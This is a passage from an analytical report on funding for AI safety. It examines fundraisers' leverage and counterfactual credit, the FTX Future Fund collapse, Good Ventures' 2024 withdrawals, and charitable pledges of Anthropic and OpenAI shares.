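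This is awkward for AI safety, which depends on these donors. The hypothetical adviser's leverage is about 4.5 with the 14 per cent share and about 0.1 with the 0.3 per cent share.

### Founders Pledge and Longview

Founders Pledge reports that for each dollar of its budget, $2 went to its recommended charities in 2020, $11 in 2023 and $16 in 2024. These figures don't show how much its members would have given without it. In 2025 the figure was $16.90, so Founders Pledge breaks even if about 6 per cent of that money would not have been given otherwise, assuming the charities are as good as the funder's own best gift. One $23 million grant made up about 12 per cent of the money that went to its recommendations that year, so a few members' unstated plans to give anyway could change the result considerably.

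Flynn-Do's own method is stricter than that headline. In its worked example, a group spends $10 and brings in $100 that donors wouldn't otherwise have given, for a starting multiplier of 10. Two adjustments follow:

- Seven of the group's ten staff have pledged to give to effective charities, and Flynn-Do assumes that each could do extra good worth twice their salary in another job. This multiplies the result by 1 ÷ (1 + 0.7 × 2), or about 0.42.
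- Of the $100, $30 goes to excellent charities, $50 to charities half as good and $20 to charities a tenth as good. This multiplies the result by 0.57.

The final multiplier is about 2.4. The adjustment for staff time matters particularly in AI safety, because someone who can explain the field to a billionaire could often work as a grantmaker or researcher instead. The same adjustment would cut the invented adviser's leverage from 9.6 to 4.

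Longview Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published a comparable figure. Giving What We Can writes in *Longview Philanthropy* that it has evaluated Longview only as a grantmaker. As a rough estimate, if each of Longview's 37 staff costs $200,000, it spends about $7.4 million a year. Manifund estimates that Longview directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, so at a relative value of 0.8 it would break even at a counterfactual share of about 15 per cent, slightly above the 14 per cent that Whitfield found among large pledgers. If Longview reaches its target of $200 million for AI safety in 2026 without hiring, the break-even share falls below 5 per cent.

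This is probably too harsh on Longview, because some of its staff work on other causes and others investigate grants, which someone would have to do anyway. Longview also works closely with each client, while a donor can use Giving What We Can's website without speaking to anyone. But donors don't pay for Longview's advice, so somebody else has to judge whether it's worth the cost. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $15.2 million for Longview's running costs (*Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)*). Earlier grants listed in *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* came to about $4 million. Coefficient presumably has its own estimate of Longview's leverage, but its policy is not to publish assessments of individual fundraising groups.

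Longview could use an existing template, Giving What We Can's *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations*, which lets any fundraising group enter its donations, costs and counterfactual estimates.

### When several organisations claim the same gift

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of Victoria, who hears about effective giving through Giving What We Can and then donates $1 million to animal charities recommended by Animal Charity Evaluators. If either organisation had been absent, she would have given the charities nothing. Victoria and each organisation can therefore claim a counterfactual impact of $1 million.

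Suppose two organisations each spent $600,000 to help raise the same $1 million. If each counted the full $1 million, each would report leverage of about 1.7. A funder who paid for both because of those figures would have spent $1.2 million, which is $200,000 more than they raised.

Whitfield knows about this problem but still counts such gifts in full, arguing that Giving What We Can should take other organisations' existence as given when making decisions. If it ignored Victoria, the whole $1 million would be lost. That's correct for Giving What We Can's own decision, but a funder supporting both organisations should add their costs together and count the gift once.

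One way to share the credit is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each party's credit is the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. Neither organisation can produce Victoria's gift alone, so whichever joins second adds the whole $1 million. Each joins second in half of the possible orders, so each gets credit for $500,000. Each then has leverage of about 0.83, the same as the pair together.

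Simple counterfactuals can also give too little credit. If two advisers would each have persuaded a donor without the other's help, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit for the gift. But if neither had been involved, the donor would have given nothing. The Shapley value again gives each of them half the credit.

Giving What We Can uses a rougher split to share credit with groups that recruit pledgers for it. It tells them to claim $10,000 for an average new pledge and claims $5,000 itself for its later work with the pledger. AI safety advisers could do something similar to avoid counting the same donation more than once. When Coefficient refers a donor to one of Longview's funds, both organisations can include the money in their totals, and the group that receives it may also credit its own fundraiser.

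### Are outside gifts worth two to five times as much?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that it can typically recommend gifts to outside donors that its staff believe are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. "Marginal" here means the last and weakest grants that Good Ventures is still willing to make. If the claim is right, clients' money has a high relative value, and an adviser needs a much smaller counterfactual share to break even. Coefficient gave four reasons:

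- Good Ventures turns down some outstanding opportunities.
- Many groups need a wider mix of funders, and policy groups benefit from donors who share their politics or come from their region.
- Other funders can correct Coefficient's blind spots.
- The whole field has too little money for the size of the risks.

A general shortage of money makes Good Ventures' next dollar more valuable too, so it can't explain a gap between that dollar and an outsider's. Coefficient's staff can miss good opportunities, which is a good reason to have independent donors, but the staff can't recommend the opportunities they miss. The claimed gap therefore depends on the grants that Good Ventures won't make and the groups that need other donors.

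Coefficient didn't publish a list of the gifts or explain how staff arrived at the range. It also compared some of the best gifts still available to outsiders with Good Ventures' weakest ones. Berger wrote in his letter for Coefficient that many of its best grants were far above its bar, so Good Ventures' best grants also beat its marginal ones. The comparison may still be right for a donor deciding where to send the next dollar, but it doesn't show that outside donors do more good on average than Good Ventures.

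Longview Philanthropy also says funding gaps can make extra donations "several times more valuable" than money from existing donors, for much the same reasons. But Longview depends on Coefficient for much of its budget and is also trying to attract donors, so this adds little independent support. Better evidence comes from the SFF evaluator's estimate that groups without Good Ventures' support faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high, though that range overlaps only the lower part of Coefficient's.

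Good Ventures gives far more now than it did in October 2025. If it funded the best available work first, its marginal grants should be weaker than they were then, which would raise the ratio. But funding from other sources has grown even faster. Manifund estimates Coefficient's share of the listed funding at nearly three-quarters in 2025 and a little over half in 2026. The other funders have probably filled some of the best gaps. Moskovitz also now gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons, whose evaluators can choose groups that Coefficient wouldn't.

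Some of the new money won't suit every group. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion this year across all its areas, and Manifund expects $250 million of its giving to go to AI safety. A group that inspects OpenAI can hardly rely on the foundation's money. Without that money, Coefficient's share for 2026 would still be more than 60 per cent.

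Coefficient doesn't appear to have updated its figure. A ratio of two is still plausible for a strong group that Good Ventures won't support, but a ratio of five needs more evidence than Coefficient has given. A donor should ask for an estimate for the specific gift, and ask why Good Ventures isn't making that gift.

### What an implicit match is worth

When a grantee limits how much of its income comes from Good Ventures, an outside gift can bring in an implicit match. If the limit is half, each outside dollar lets the group accept one more from Good Ventures. If the limit is 40 per cent, each outside dollar lets it accept only 67 cents more. If the group isn't near its limit, there is no match.

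A matched dollar does less than two dollars' worth of good because Good Ventures would have spent its dollar on something else. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 at this group and 0.8 at the place where Good Ventures would otherwise have sent it. The outside donor's dollar then adds 1 and Good Ventures' dollar adds 0.2, the difference between the two uses, for a total of 1.2.

More generally, if an outside dollar brings in *m* matching dollars that would each have been worth *v* elsewhere, it yields 1 + *m*(1 − *v*). With a one-to-one match, it yields 2 only if Good Ventures' dollar would otherwise have done no good. If Good Ventures' dollar would have done more good elsewhere, the outside dollar yields less than 1.

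This also helps test the two-to-five claim, which measures value in units of Good Ventures' marginal grant. If that grant is worth 0.8, then 1.2 is 1.5 times as much, still short of two. Suppose the group is *b* times as good as the marginal grant. The outside dollar is then worth *b*, and moving Good Ventures' dollar from its marginal grant to the group adds *b* − 1, for a total of 2*b* − 1. That total reaches two if the group is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and five if it is three times as good. Matching can therefore make a gift to a moderately better grantee worth much more, but it can't make a gift to an average one worth twice as much.

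Coefficient occasionally offers formal matches, but a match brings in no extra money if Good Ventures would have made the same grant without the donor.

### Diminishing returns, and the case for funding the work itself

A good multiplier for the past doesn't guarantee a good return on the next dollar. An adviser normally begins with friends of existing donors and people who already worry about AI, then moves on to harder cases. Suppose the invented adviser's budget grows in three steps, with a relative value of 0.8 throughout:

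| Budget | Extra money moved | Counterfactual share | Leverage of this step | Average leverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | $20M | 30% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Second $500,000 | $5M | 15% | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Third $500,000 | $2M | 15% | 0.5 | 3.8 |

A funder who saw an average return of 5.4 and paid for the third step would have got back only half the value of the money spent on it. The average return would then be 3.8, which is still too high to show that the third step was a mistake.

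Giving What We Can warned in *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation executive summary* that it expected its marginal returns to be considerably lower than its average. Yet *GWWC's giving multiplier*, an outside evaluation by the research group CEARCH, forecast a marginal multiplier of about 13 for 2025, nearly twice the average that Giving What We Can later reported for that year. The reported average doesn't disprove the forecast, because the two figures measure different things, but a funder should be cautious about a forecast that high.

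Marginal returns can rise as a charity spends more on fundraising. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's announcement imagined a charity that could buy a costly website that would make all its later advertising more effective. With £200,000, the charity does best with a cheap site and raises 3.8 times its budget. With £500,000, it can afford the better site and raises 4.8 times its budget, so the extra £300,000 brings in about 5.5 times its cost. Rising returns are more plausible for an organisation with thousands of small donors than for an adviser who must spend many hours with each client.

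The money raised may also buy less by the time it arrives. Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, a Slovenian newspaper article, reports that new donations could push the marginal cost of saving a child's life from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. If a fundraiser spends $1 now and brings in $6 after the cost reaches $15,000, that $6 will buy only what $2 buys today. Coefficient has already conceded that its $1 billion gift to the charity evaluator GiveWell will lower the marginal value of money that GiveWell directs, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*.

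The same could happen in AI safety if a lot of new money arrives before there are enough good organisations to use it. With a 30 per cent counterfactual share, the invented adviser breaks even if the money it raises is worth 8 per cent as much as money spent now, which leaves a comfortable margin. With a 5 per cent share, the money has to be worth at least half as much.

Giving What We Can's *Our impact* acknowledges that when the multiplier is below 1, the money would do more good given directly to charities. There are other reasons to fund AI safety work directly. A researcher paid this year can produce results this year, while an adviser's new client may take several years to make a large gift. If AI develops as quickly as many funders expect, some of that money will come too late. Good organisations also make fundraising easier, because advisers need something worth recommending. Funders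 can also check whether a lab published its research, but they can only guess what a donor would have done without advice.

These arguments are stronger now that so much money is expected anyway. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. An adviser who meets them today can't take credit for that promise, but could still persuade them to give to better groups. Moving a $100 million gift from groups with a relative value of 0.5 to groups with a relative value of 0.6 would add $10 million of value, 20 times the hypothetical adviser's budget. But the adviser would deserve little credit if a competitor would have given the donor the same advice a month later.

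## What happens when a major donor fails or withdraws?

An estimate of leverage counts a donor's promise as money received, but donors can go bankrupt or change their minds. AI safety groups have faced both. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which ended its grantmaking fund. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, though it still had plenty of money.

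### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps $1 billion, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in its first four months. About $20 million of this went to AI, $30 million to biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes, and $34 million to effective altruism.

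The fund's largest experiment was regranting, in which it gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to recommend grants. The fund approved their choices unless staff saw a likely harm or a conflict of interest, usually in less than 72 hours. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and recommended a grant for him. The fund approved it within a day, and Leach went into biosecurity policy instead of taking a job at a law firm.

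By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, although more than half of the regrantors hadn't made any. The fund had accepted 4 per cent of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call. Beckstead and colleagues found that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar, and that they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the opportunities it funded. They were also happy with the quality of the regrants, but judged them after only a few months.

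The fund's staff made the biggest grants themselves, and some went to groups they knew well. Fortune (2022) noted that Longview got $15 million while its website listed two of the fund's leaders, Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill, as advisers.

By September 1 the FTX Future Fund had committed more than $210 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). That total doesn't show how much money grantees had received.

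### The collapse and the claims for repayment

In early November FTX's customers tried to withdraw money that the exchange didn't have. The Future Fund's team resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

When FTX collapsed, some grantees had made plans around money that never came, and others held money that might belong to FTX's customers. The American Bankruptcy Institute summarised a Reuters report that at least 20 researchers at top universities had won grants of more than $100,000 each. Some were left without their funding, and others tried to repay it before a court could order them to.

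FTX's grantees had reason to worry, because US bankruptcy law lets an estate try to recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed. The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period. A recipient that acted in good faith is usually safe only if it gave something of similar value in return, which a charity seldom does. Effective Ventures, then the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate also sought records from the Center for AI Safety on $6.5 million in payments.

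Nobody seems to have counted the people who changed careers because of FTX's money. One person in the field later guessed that hundreds might have made costly moves that they regretted once the money was gone. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees whom FTX's fund had never paid and from those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. According to its grant page, it eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change their career plans. It also supported some of the affected organisations separately.

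### A higher bar for everyone

Only about 15 per cent of the Future Fund's early money went to AI, so the collapse probably harmed AI safety more through its effect on Open Philanthropy than through the loss of the fund's own grants. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it was pausing most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy would honour its existing promises and protect its core grantees from damaging disruption. But it now had many more applicants, so it would have to refuse more of them.

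The pause lasted from November until around the end of December. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained how he and his colleagues set the new bar for grants. They ranked nearly all their grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-associated funders, and sorted them into tiers. They then worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20–50 years. With a real return of 5 per cent, spending 8 per cent of the starting capital each year uses it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5 per cent does so in about 50. They set the bar at the tier where spending fitted that budget, adjusted with what Karnofsky called a heavy dose of intuition.

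He estimated that about 55 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have met the new bar. The other 45 per cent went to grants it would now have refused.

FTX's collapse was only one reason applicants faced a higher bar for grants. Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, while the number of people seeking grants was growing. Karnofsky still expected total spending in these areas to hold steady or rise. The bar rose mainly because more applicants were competing for the money.

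### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new ones in the near term. The sub-causes it was leaving accounted for less than 5 per cent of its annual giving and less than 10 per cent of its giving in any one focus area. It said that working on so many strategies had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

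Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of what they were dropping. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and an evaluator in SFF's 2024 round, made his own list of affected AI work:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and on how to regulate explosive economic growth
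- groups from the rationality community, including Lightcone and MIRI
- outreach to high school students

Good Ventures also stopped funding work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates. A research group that had relied on it for both had to look for other donors, and found one that would support only its insect work.

Alexander Berger apologised to the grantees on Open Philanthropy's behalf for the surprise. Open Philanthropy's announcement quotes him calling such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk". He also said that Good Ventures had made the decision, and that his own staff would now be able to fund less of what they wanted to.

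In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz said his reasons went beyond protecting his reputation, which critics had assumed was his motive. Supporting each cause also caused him stress and used up attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. He felt responsible for what his grants led to, and had disagreed with the results too often to trust anyone else's judgement by default, including Open Philanthropy's. He wrote that he no longer wanted to discover he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. He generally thought the abandoned work was valuable and hoped that donors who believed in it more strongly would take it over.

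Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that this was closer to a blacklist than a shorter list of priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded, yet it could no longer get a grant. Moskovitz largely accepted the description. He said he couldn't get to know every grantee, so he had to exclude whole categories. That's an understandable way to save time, but a group can lose its funding because of what others in its category do.

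Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on SFF and Lightspeed Grants, which might have brought in other donors. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility. When FTX appeared, he had felt that the field was finally getting more funders.

### Todd's estimates, and whether the gap has closed

Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, guessed that many groups in the excluded categories could reach only about 25 per cent of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He also estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did in the latest SFF round. He published no calculation for either number, but based the second on his experience of comparing applicants in that round. SFF had planned to give $5–15 million in the round and gave more than $19 million,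 which still left funding gaps.

The 25 per cent guess is fairly close to Manifund's figures for 2025, in which funders other than Coefficient supplied 28 per cent of the listed money.

The range for the funding bar is also plausible. Suppose the value of the next dollar halves whenever a category's funding doubles. If other donors treated every group alike, a small category cut off from three-quarters of the money would face a bar about four times as high. But donors such as Tallinn can favour groups that Good Ventures won't support. If their grants brought the category up to a third of the money it would otherwise have had, the bar would be three times as high. At two-thirds, it would be 1.5 times as high.

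Todd expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, and they have covered some of them. By Manifund's estimates, funders other than Coefficient will give about $850 million in 2026, up from about $157 million in 2025. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, their giving will still almost quadruple. Some of that money comes from Moskovitz, through SFF.

Good Ventures has also reversed part of its decision. In October 2025, Berger wrote in an update to Open Philanthropy's announcement that Good Ventures was again open to work on the moral status of AI systems and would consider right-of-centre AI policy groups case by case. He didn't mention the rationality community or high school outreach. Nobody seems to have redone Todd's estimate, but a group in the remaining categories probably faces a smaller disadvantage than it did in 2024.

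### How a temporary funder can leave a field worse off

Suppose ten projects each need $1 million a year, and they produce 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 unit of good per dollar. One funder has $5 million. A second funder arrives with $3 million, which leads two more people to leave their jobs and start projects that produce 6.5 and 5.5 units per dollar. Then the second funder fails.

| | Money available | Projects seeking it | Funding bar |
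|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second funder | $5M | 10 | 6 |
| While it is giving | $8M | 12 | 5 |
| After it fails | $5M | 12 | 6.5 |

The project worth 6 had a secure grant before the second funder existed. It never took that funder's money, but it has no grant after the funder fails, because a stronger new project has taken its place. Roughly the same thing happened after FTX collapsed, when people who had never applied to the Future Fund found that Open Philanthropy had become harder to convince.

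When a donor withdraws from some areas, as Good Ventures did, its money goes to other work instead of disappearing, so most of the loss falls on the excluded groups, and some of their competitors may gain. In both cases, though, organisations had hired people and signed leases on the assumption that a funder would continue, and those costs continue after the grants end.

### Reserves, longer grants and caps

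A group with six months of spending in the bank has time to find another donor or close in an orderly way. A group that spends $2 million a year would need to hold $1 million. If the whole field spent $1 billion a year, six-month reserves would tie up $500 million, which is hard to accept for donors who think the next few years matter most. Reserves also offer little protection against a bankruptcy claim if the money in them came from the bankrupt donor.

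A shared emergency fund would need less money than separate reserves, as long as only a few groups needed it at once. It could have handled the 2024 exits, but a failure of Coefficient's main donors would overwhelm it.

Multi-year grants protect a group from a donor's change of mind, but a promise from an insolvent donor is worth little. Money paid in advance is safer, though it leaves the donor with less control if the work goes badly. A reasonable compromise is a long notice period and a final grant. One person in the 2024 discussion compared this to US law on mass layoffs, which requires employers to warn workers. When one donor drops a whole category, all the grantees in that category ask the same few people for money at once, so they need longer to find it than a single group would.

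A cap on any one donor's share can harm a group if it comes too early. Suppose a group gets $1.6 million a year from Good Ventures and $400,000 from everyone else. A strict cap of 50 per cent would allow Good Ventures to give only $400,000, so the group would lose 60 per cent of its income to avoid the risk of losing 80 per cent. It would do better to keep the large grant and lower Good Ventures' share gradually as other donors join.

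### More funders, or one good one?

More funders make a total loss much less likely but partial losses more common. Suppose each funder has a 5 per cent chance of failing or withdrawing in a given year. A field with one funder has a 5 per cent chance of losing all its funding. A field with four equal and independent funders has a 19 per cent chance of losing at least one, but less than one chance in 100,000 of losing all four.

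Real funders aren't independent. Open Philanthropy's assets fell by almost half the year FTX failed, because both fortunes depended on technology and cryptocurrency investors staying optimistic. Four donors who all hold shares in AI companies would provide much less protection than calculated.

Concentrated funding also has advantages. A large funder can employ specialists, and grantees can write one application instead of ten. It can also be steadier than its critics allow. Good Ventures has supported the field for about a decade, and its 2024 exits affected less than 5% of its giving. When FTX failed, Open Philanthropy was large enough to compare grants across the whole field and protect the groups it thought mattered most. Several small foundations would have struggled to do that so quickly. One person in the 2024 discussion said that when a field has many funders, it is harder to keep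 money from projects that embarrass everyone, and thought that FTX's hurried grants had funded such projects.

But the owners of a large funder are no less likely to change their preferences than the owners of a small one. When Good Ventures withdrew funding in 2024, neither its wealth nor the quality of its grantees' work had changed, so the grantees could have done little to prevent it.

Good Ventures could create another funder by giving a large sum to an independent grantmaker and keeping no control over it. Moskovitz once proposed this, but his team persuaded him that the public would still blame him for the grants. He said people in San Francisco held him responsible for a district attorney he hadn't voted for, because a group he had funded for other work later supported the man. Habryka thought such an endowment would still have been worth the embarrassment, because it would have given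 the field a funder that Good Ventures couldn't shut down.

Several donors could also share one expert staff, which would keep most of the benefits of concentration without relying on one fortune. Moskovitz hoped Open Philanthropy would work this way, and offered to give up his board seat. Habryka doubted that a new donor could trust Open Philanthropy's staff to ignore what Good Ventures wanted. Coefficient now advises many other donors, so it could help settle the question by publishing how much of their money it has sent to the kinds of work that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024.

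## What changes when the money comes from AI companies and their staff?

The next big source of money for AI safety may be shares in AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, priced its first public share sale at $83 a share on November 18, 2026, and trading began the next day, according to SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO*. The company, its founders and its employees have promised to give away about 3 billion shares, worth roughly $250 billion at that price. That is more than 130 times what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give this year. But none of the promises reserves a fixed part for AI safety, and very little of the money has reached charities.

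### What Anthropic's founders have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. The shareholdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.70 billion shares, so the pledges cover about 1.36 billion, worth $113 billion at $83 a share. An Associated Press report carried by KSL puts the figure at $112 billion. A month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the share price from the last private funding round. The pledges would be worth $163 billion at $120 a share and $54 billion at $40.

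The founders can also change their minds. Anthropic calls the pledges voluntary and revocable in its filing for the share sale (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The timing, amounts and recipients are all undecided, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*. A founder who kept everything would break a public promise but, like a signatory of the Giving Pledge, would not be in breach of contract.

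Some of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI safety. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one co-founder will soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

### Staff pledges and the company's match

When employees donate vested shares to charity, Anthropic can also donate non-voting "Class N" shares. It gives one share for each share donated by people whose offer letters date from May 17, 2024 or later, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. For people who joined earlier, it gives up to three. About half of the staff take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

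Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before September 30. TechCrunch estimates, as relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, that the employees' own pledges are worth about $23 billion and the match about $53 billion. These figures seem to assume a share price of about $95. At $83, they would be about $20 billion and $46 billion. If every pledge is matched at either 3-to-1 or 1-to-1, about 65 per cent of the pledged shares must qualify for the higher rate, so most of this money depends on the choices of people who joined Anthropic before mid-2024.

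Other shareholders pay for the match because each new share reduces the fraction of the company they own. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic presented this cost to prospective investors as a non-cash expense.

Anthropic and its staff have already donated some of this money. Employees gave shares in August 2026, and in October the company issued about 28 million matching shares, which its board valued at $2 billion. The staff's own gifts must have been worth between $0.7 billion (if all were matched 3-to-1) and $2 billion (if all were matched 1-to-1). Charities therefore received $2.7–4 billion in shares, probably more than AI safety's listed funders will give in all of 2026. But these charities include donor-advised funds, and nobody has published a list of who received what.

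### The Public Benefit Fund

In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 18, 2026), Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Faisal reports that the fund now has 846.8 million shares, which would be worth $70 billion at $83 each. The board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time its value rises by half. UA.News puts the next threshold at $124.50 a share, at which an extra 2 per cent would be worth about $42 billion.

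Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it still controls the shares it moved there. It set the fund up as a limited liability company rather than a 501(c)(3) so that the fund could give in different ways, including large donations to ordinary charities or direct payments to groups of people. Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving anywhere.

AI safety may get little from this fund. Anthropic says its safety research has commercial value as well as public benefit, so it keeps that work inside the company. Its main example of what the fund might tackle is AI's effect on jobs. UA.News describes $200 million for research on workers as the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic had already announced that money in July. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) lists five priorities for the money, including income support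 and retraining, and none of them is AI safety.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and it already owns shares in the company. Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (September 2025) that the foundation's stake would exceed $100 billion. By spring 2026, its 25.8 per cent stake was worth about $220 billion, based on a company valuation of $850 billion. The foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in total this year, and $1 billion is less than half of 1 per cent of the value of its stake.

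The grants the foundation has described publicly are mostly for causes other than AI safety. Taylor announced a $50 million round for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, and in September 2026 the foundation committed $60 million over three years to AI forecasting for smallholder farmers. Manifund's $250 million estimate for AI safety may still turn out to be right, but outsiders can't check it against a list of grants.

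The table values Anthropic's shares at $83.

| Source | Promised or held | Handed over so far | Set aside for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $113B, revocable | No published total | Nothing announced |
| Anthropic's staff | About $20B in pledges | $0.7–2B in August 2026 | No published breakdown |
| Anthropic's match | About $46B in reserved shares | $2B in October 2026 | Follows the staff's choices |
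| Public Benefit Fund | $70B | Shares moved to a company that Anthropic owns | Nothing announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $220B stake | $1B planned for 2026 | $250M for 2026, by Manifund's estimate |

The four Anthropic rows add up to about 18 per cent of the company's shares, close to Anthropic's own figure of "roughly 20%". Even 1 per cent of that money would give AI safety $2.5 billion, more than Manifund expects from all its listed funders this year. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions, the best clue to where the money will go, suggest that much of it will fund AI safety research and groups connected with effective altruism.

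### From a vested share to a grant

Suppose an engineer called Nadia joined Anthropic in 2023 and qualifies for the 3-to-1 match.

- **By August 2026**, some of her shares have vested, which means they are hers to keep. She gives 1,400 of them, worth $100,000 at the board's valuation of $71.43, to a donor-advised fund. (Anthropic works with several providers, including one called Daffy.)
- **In October**, Anthropic adds 4,200 Class N shares, worth $300,000. Nadia's account now holds $400,000 in shares.
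- **On November 19**, trading begins. At the offer price of $83, the account is worth about $465,000. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally turn into ordinary shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so the account should get the same price for both kinds.
- **In spring 2027**, most employees become free to sell or give away the bulk of their shares. Until then a lock-up stops them. Lock-ups usually also bind anyone who received shares before the listing, so Nadia's account may have to wait too.
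- **From then on**, the account can sell its shares, and Nadia can recommend a grant to an AI safety group. She could do so that week or in 2040.

Nadia has already taken her tax deduction, so after the lock-up ends she has no financial reason to distribute the money quickly. A journalist could accurately report that she and Anthropic together gave $400,000 to charity in 2026, even though no researcher had received any of it.

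The match makes her gift extraordinarily cheap. Assume that she is in the top federal tax bracket, got the shares for almost nothing and has held them for over a year. If she had sold them for $100,000, she would have kept about $76,000 after federal tax. By donating them she saves about $35,000 through the deduction, so the gift really costs her $41,000. For that, charities get $400,000, almost $10 for every dollar she gives up. (State tax and the limits on deductions would change these figures somewhat.)

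But the match apparently applies only to charities. If Nadia gives the same $100,000 in shares to a 501(c)(4) that lobbies for AI regulation, the group gets $100,000 instead of $400,000. Lobbying would have to do more than four times as much good per dollar for her to prefer it, even before counting the tax deduction. For a donor without a match, the deduction alone means lobbying has to do about 1.5 times as much good. Anthropic's staff may care about AI policy, but the match gives them a strong incentive to fund research and other charitable work.

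An adviser who persuades a hesitant employee to keep a $100,000 pledge can therefore bring in up to $400,000, which is a much better opportunity than sending another email to someone who already gets 20 a week.

### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that wealth from the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving across all causes.

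The Anthropic promises and the OpenAI Foundation's stake together come to about $470 billion, so giving $37 billion a year would mean spending about 8 per cent of it annually. Spending 5 per cent, the minimum for a US private foundation, would come to about $23 billion a year. At the OpenAI Foundation's current pace, the total would be about $2 billion. So $37 billion a year is a reasonable estimate of what these people and institutions might eventually give, but a poor forecast for 2027.

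Ransohoff thinks the harder problem will be finding enough capable people and organisations to use the money. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that connects funders with scientific projects, made a similar point to the Associated Press. Ransohoff also wrote that traditional philanthropic organisations and people "won't cut it" and that the work needs the kind of talent technology companies hire. This angered many readers who work for charities.

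One of them replied that the people she wants to recruit already exist, and are underpaid and exhausted. The United States has more than 1.5 million 501(c)(3) organisations, and 88 per cent of them spend less than $500,000 a year. A yearly budget of $50 billion could give $250,000 each to 200,000 organisations, about one in eight of the total. On this view, the donors just don't find the available charities impressive. Another reader objected that donors' preferences would shape everything, with little regard for what communities want. This reader pointed to MacKenzie Scott, whose large gifts come with few conditions, and said that studies of the recipients hadn't found the wasteful spending that sceptics feared.

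Ransohoff's defenders answered that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, and that these donors want evidence of results, which most charities don't provide. One defender had tried to raise money from effective altruists for a nonprofit outside their usual causes and found it extremely hard. The defenders advised the critics to make a case such donors would find convincing.

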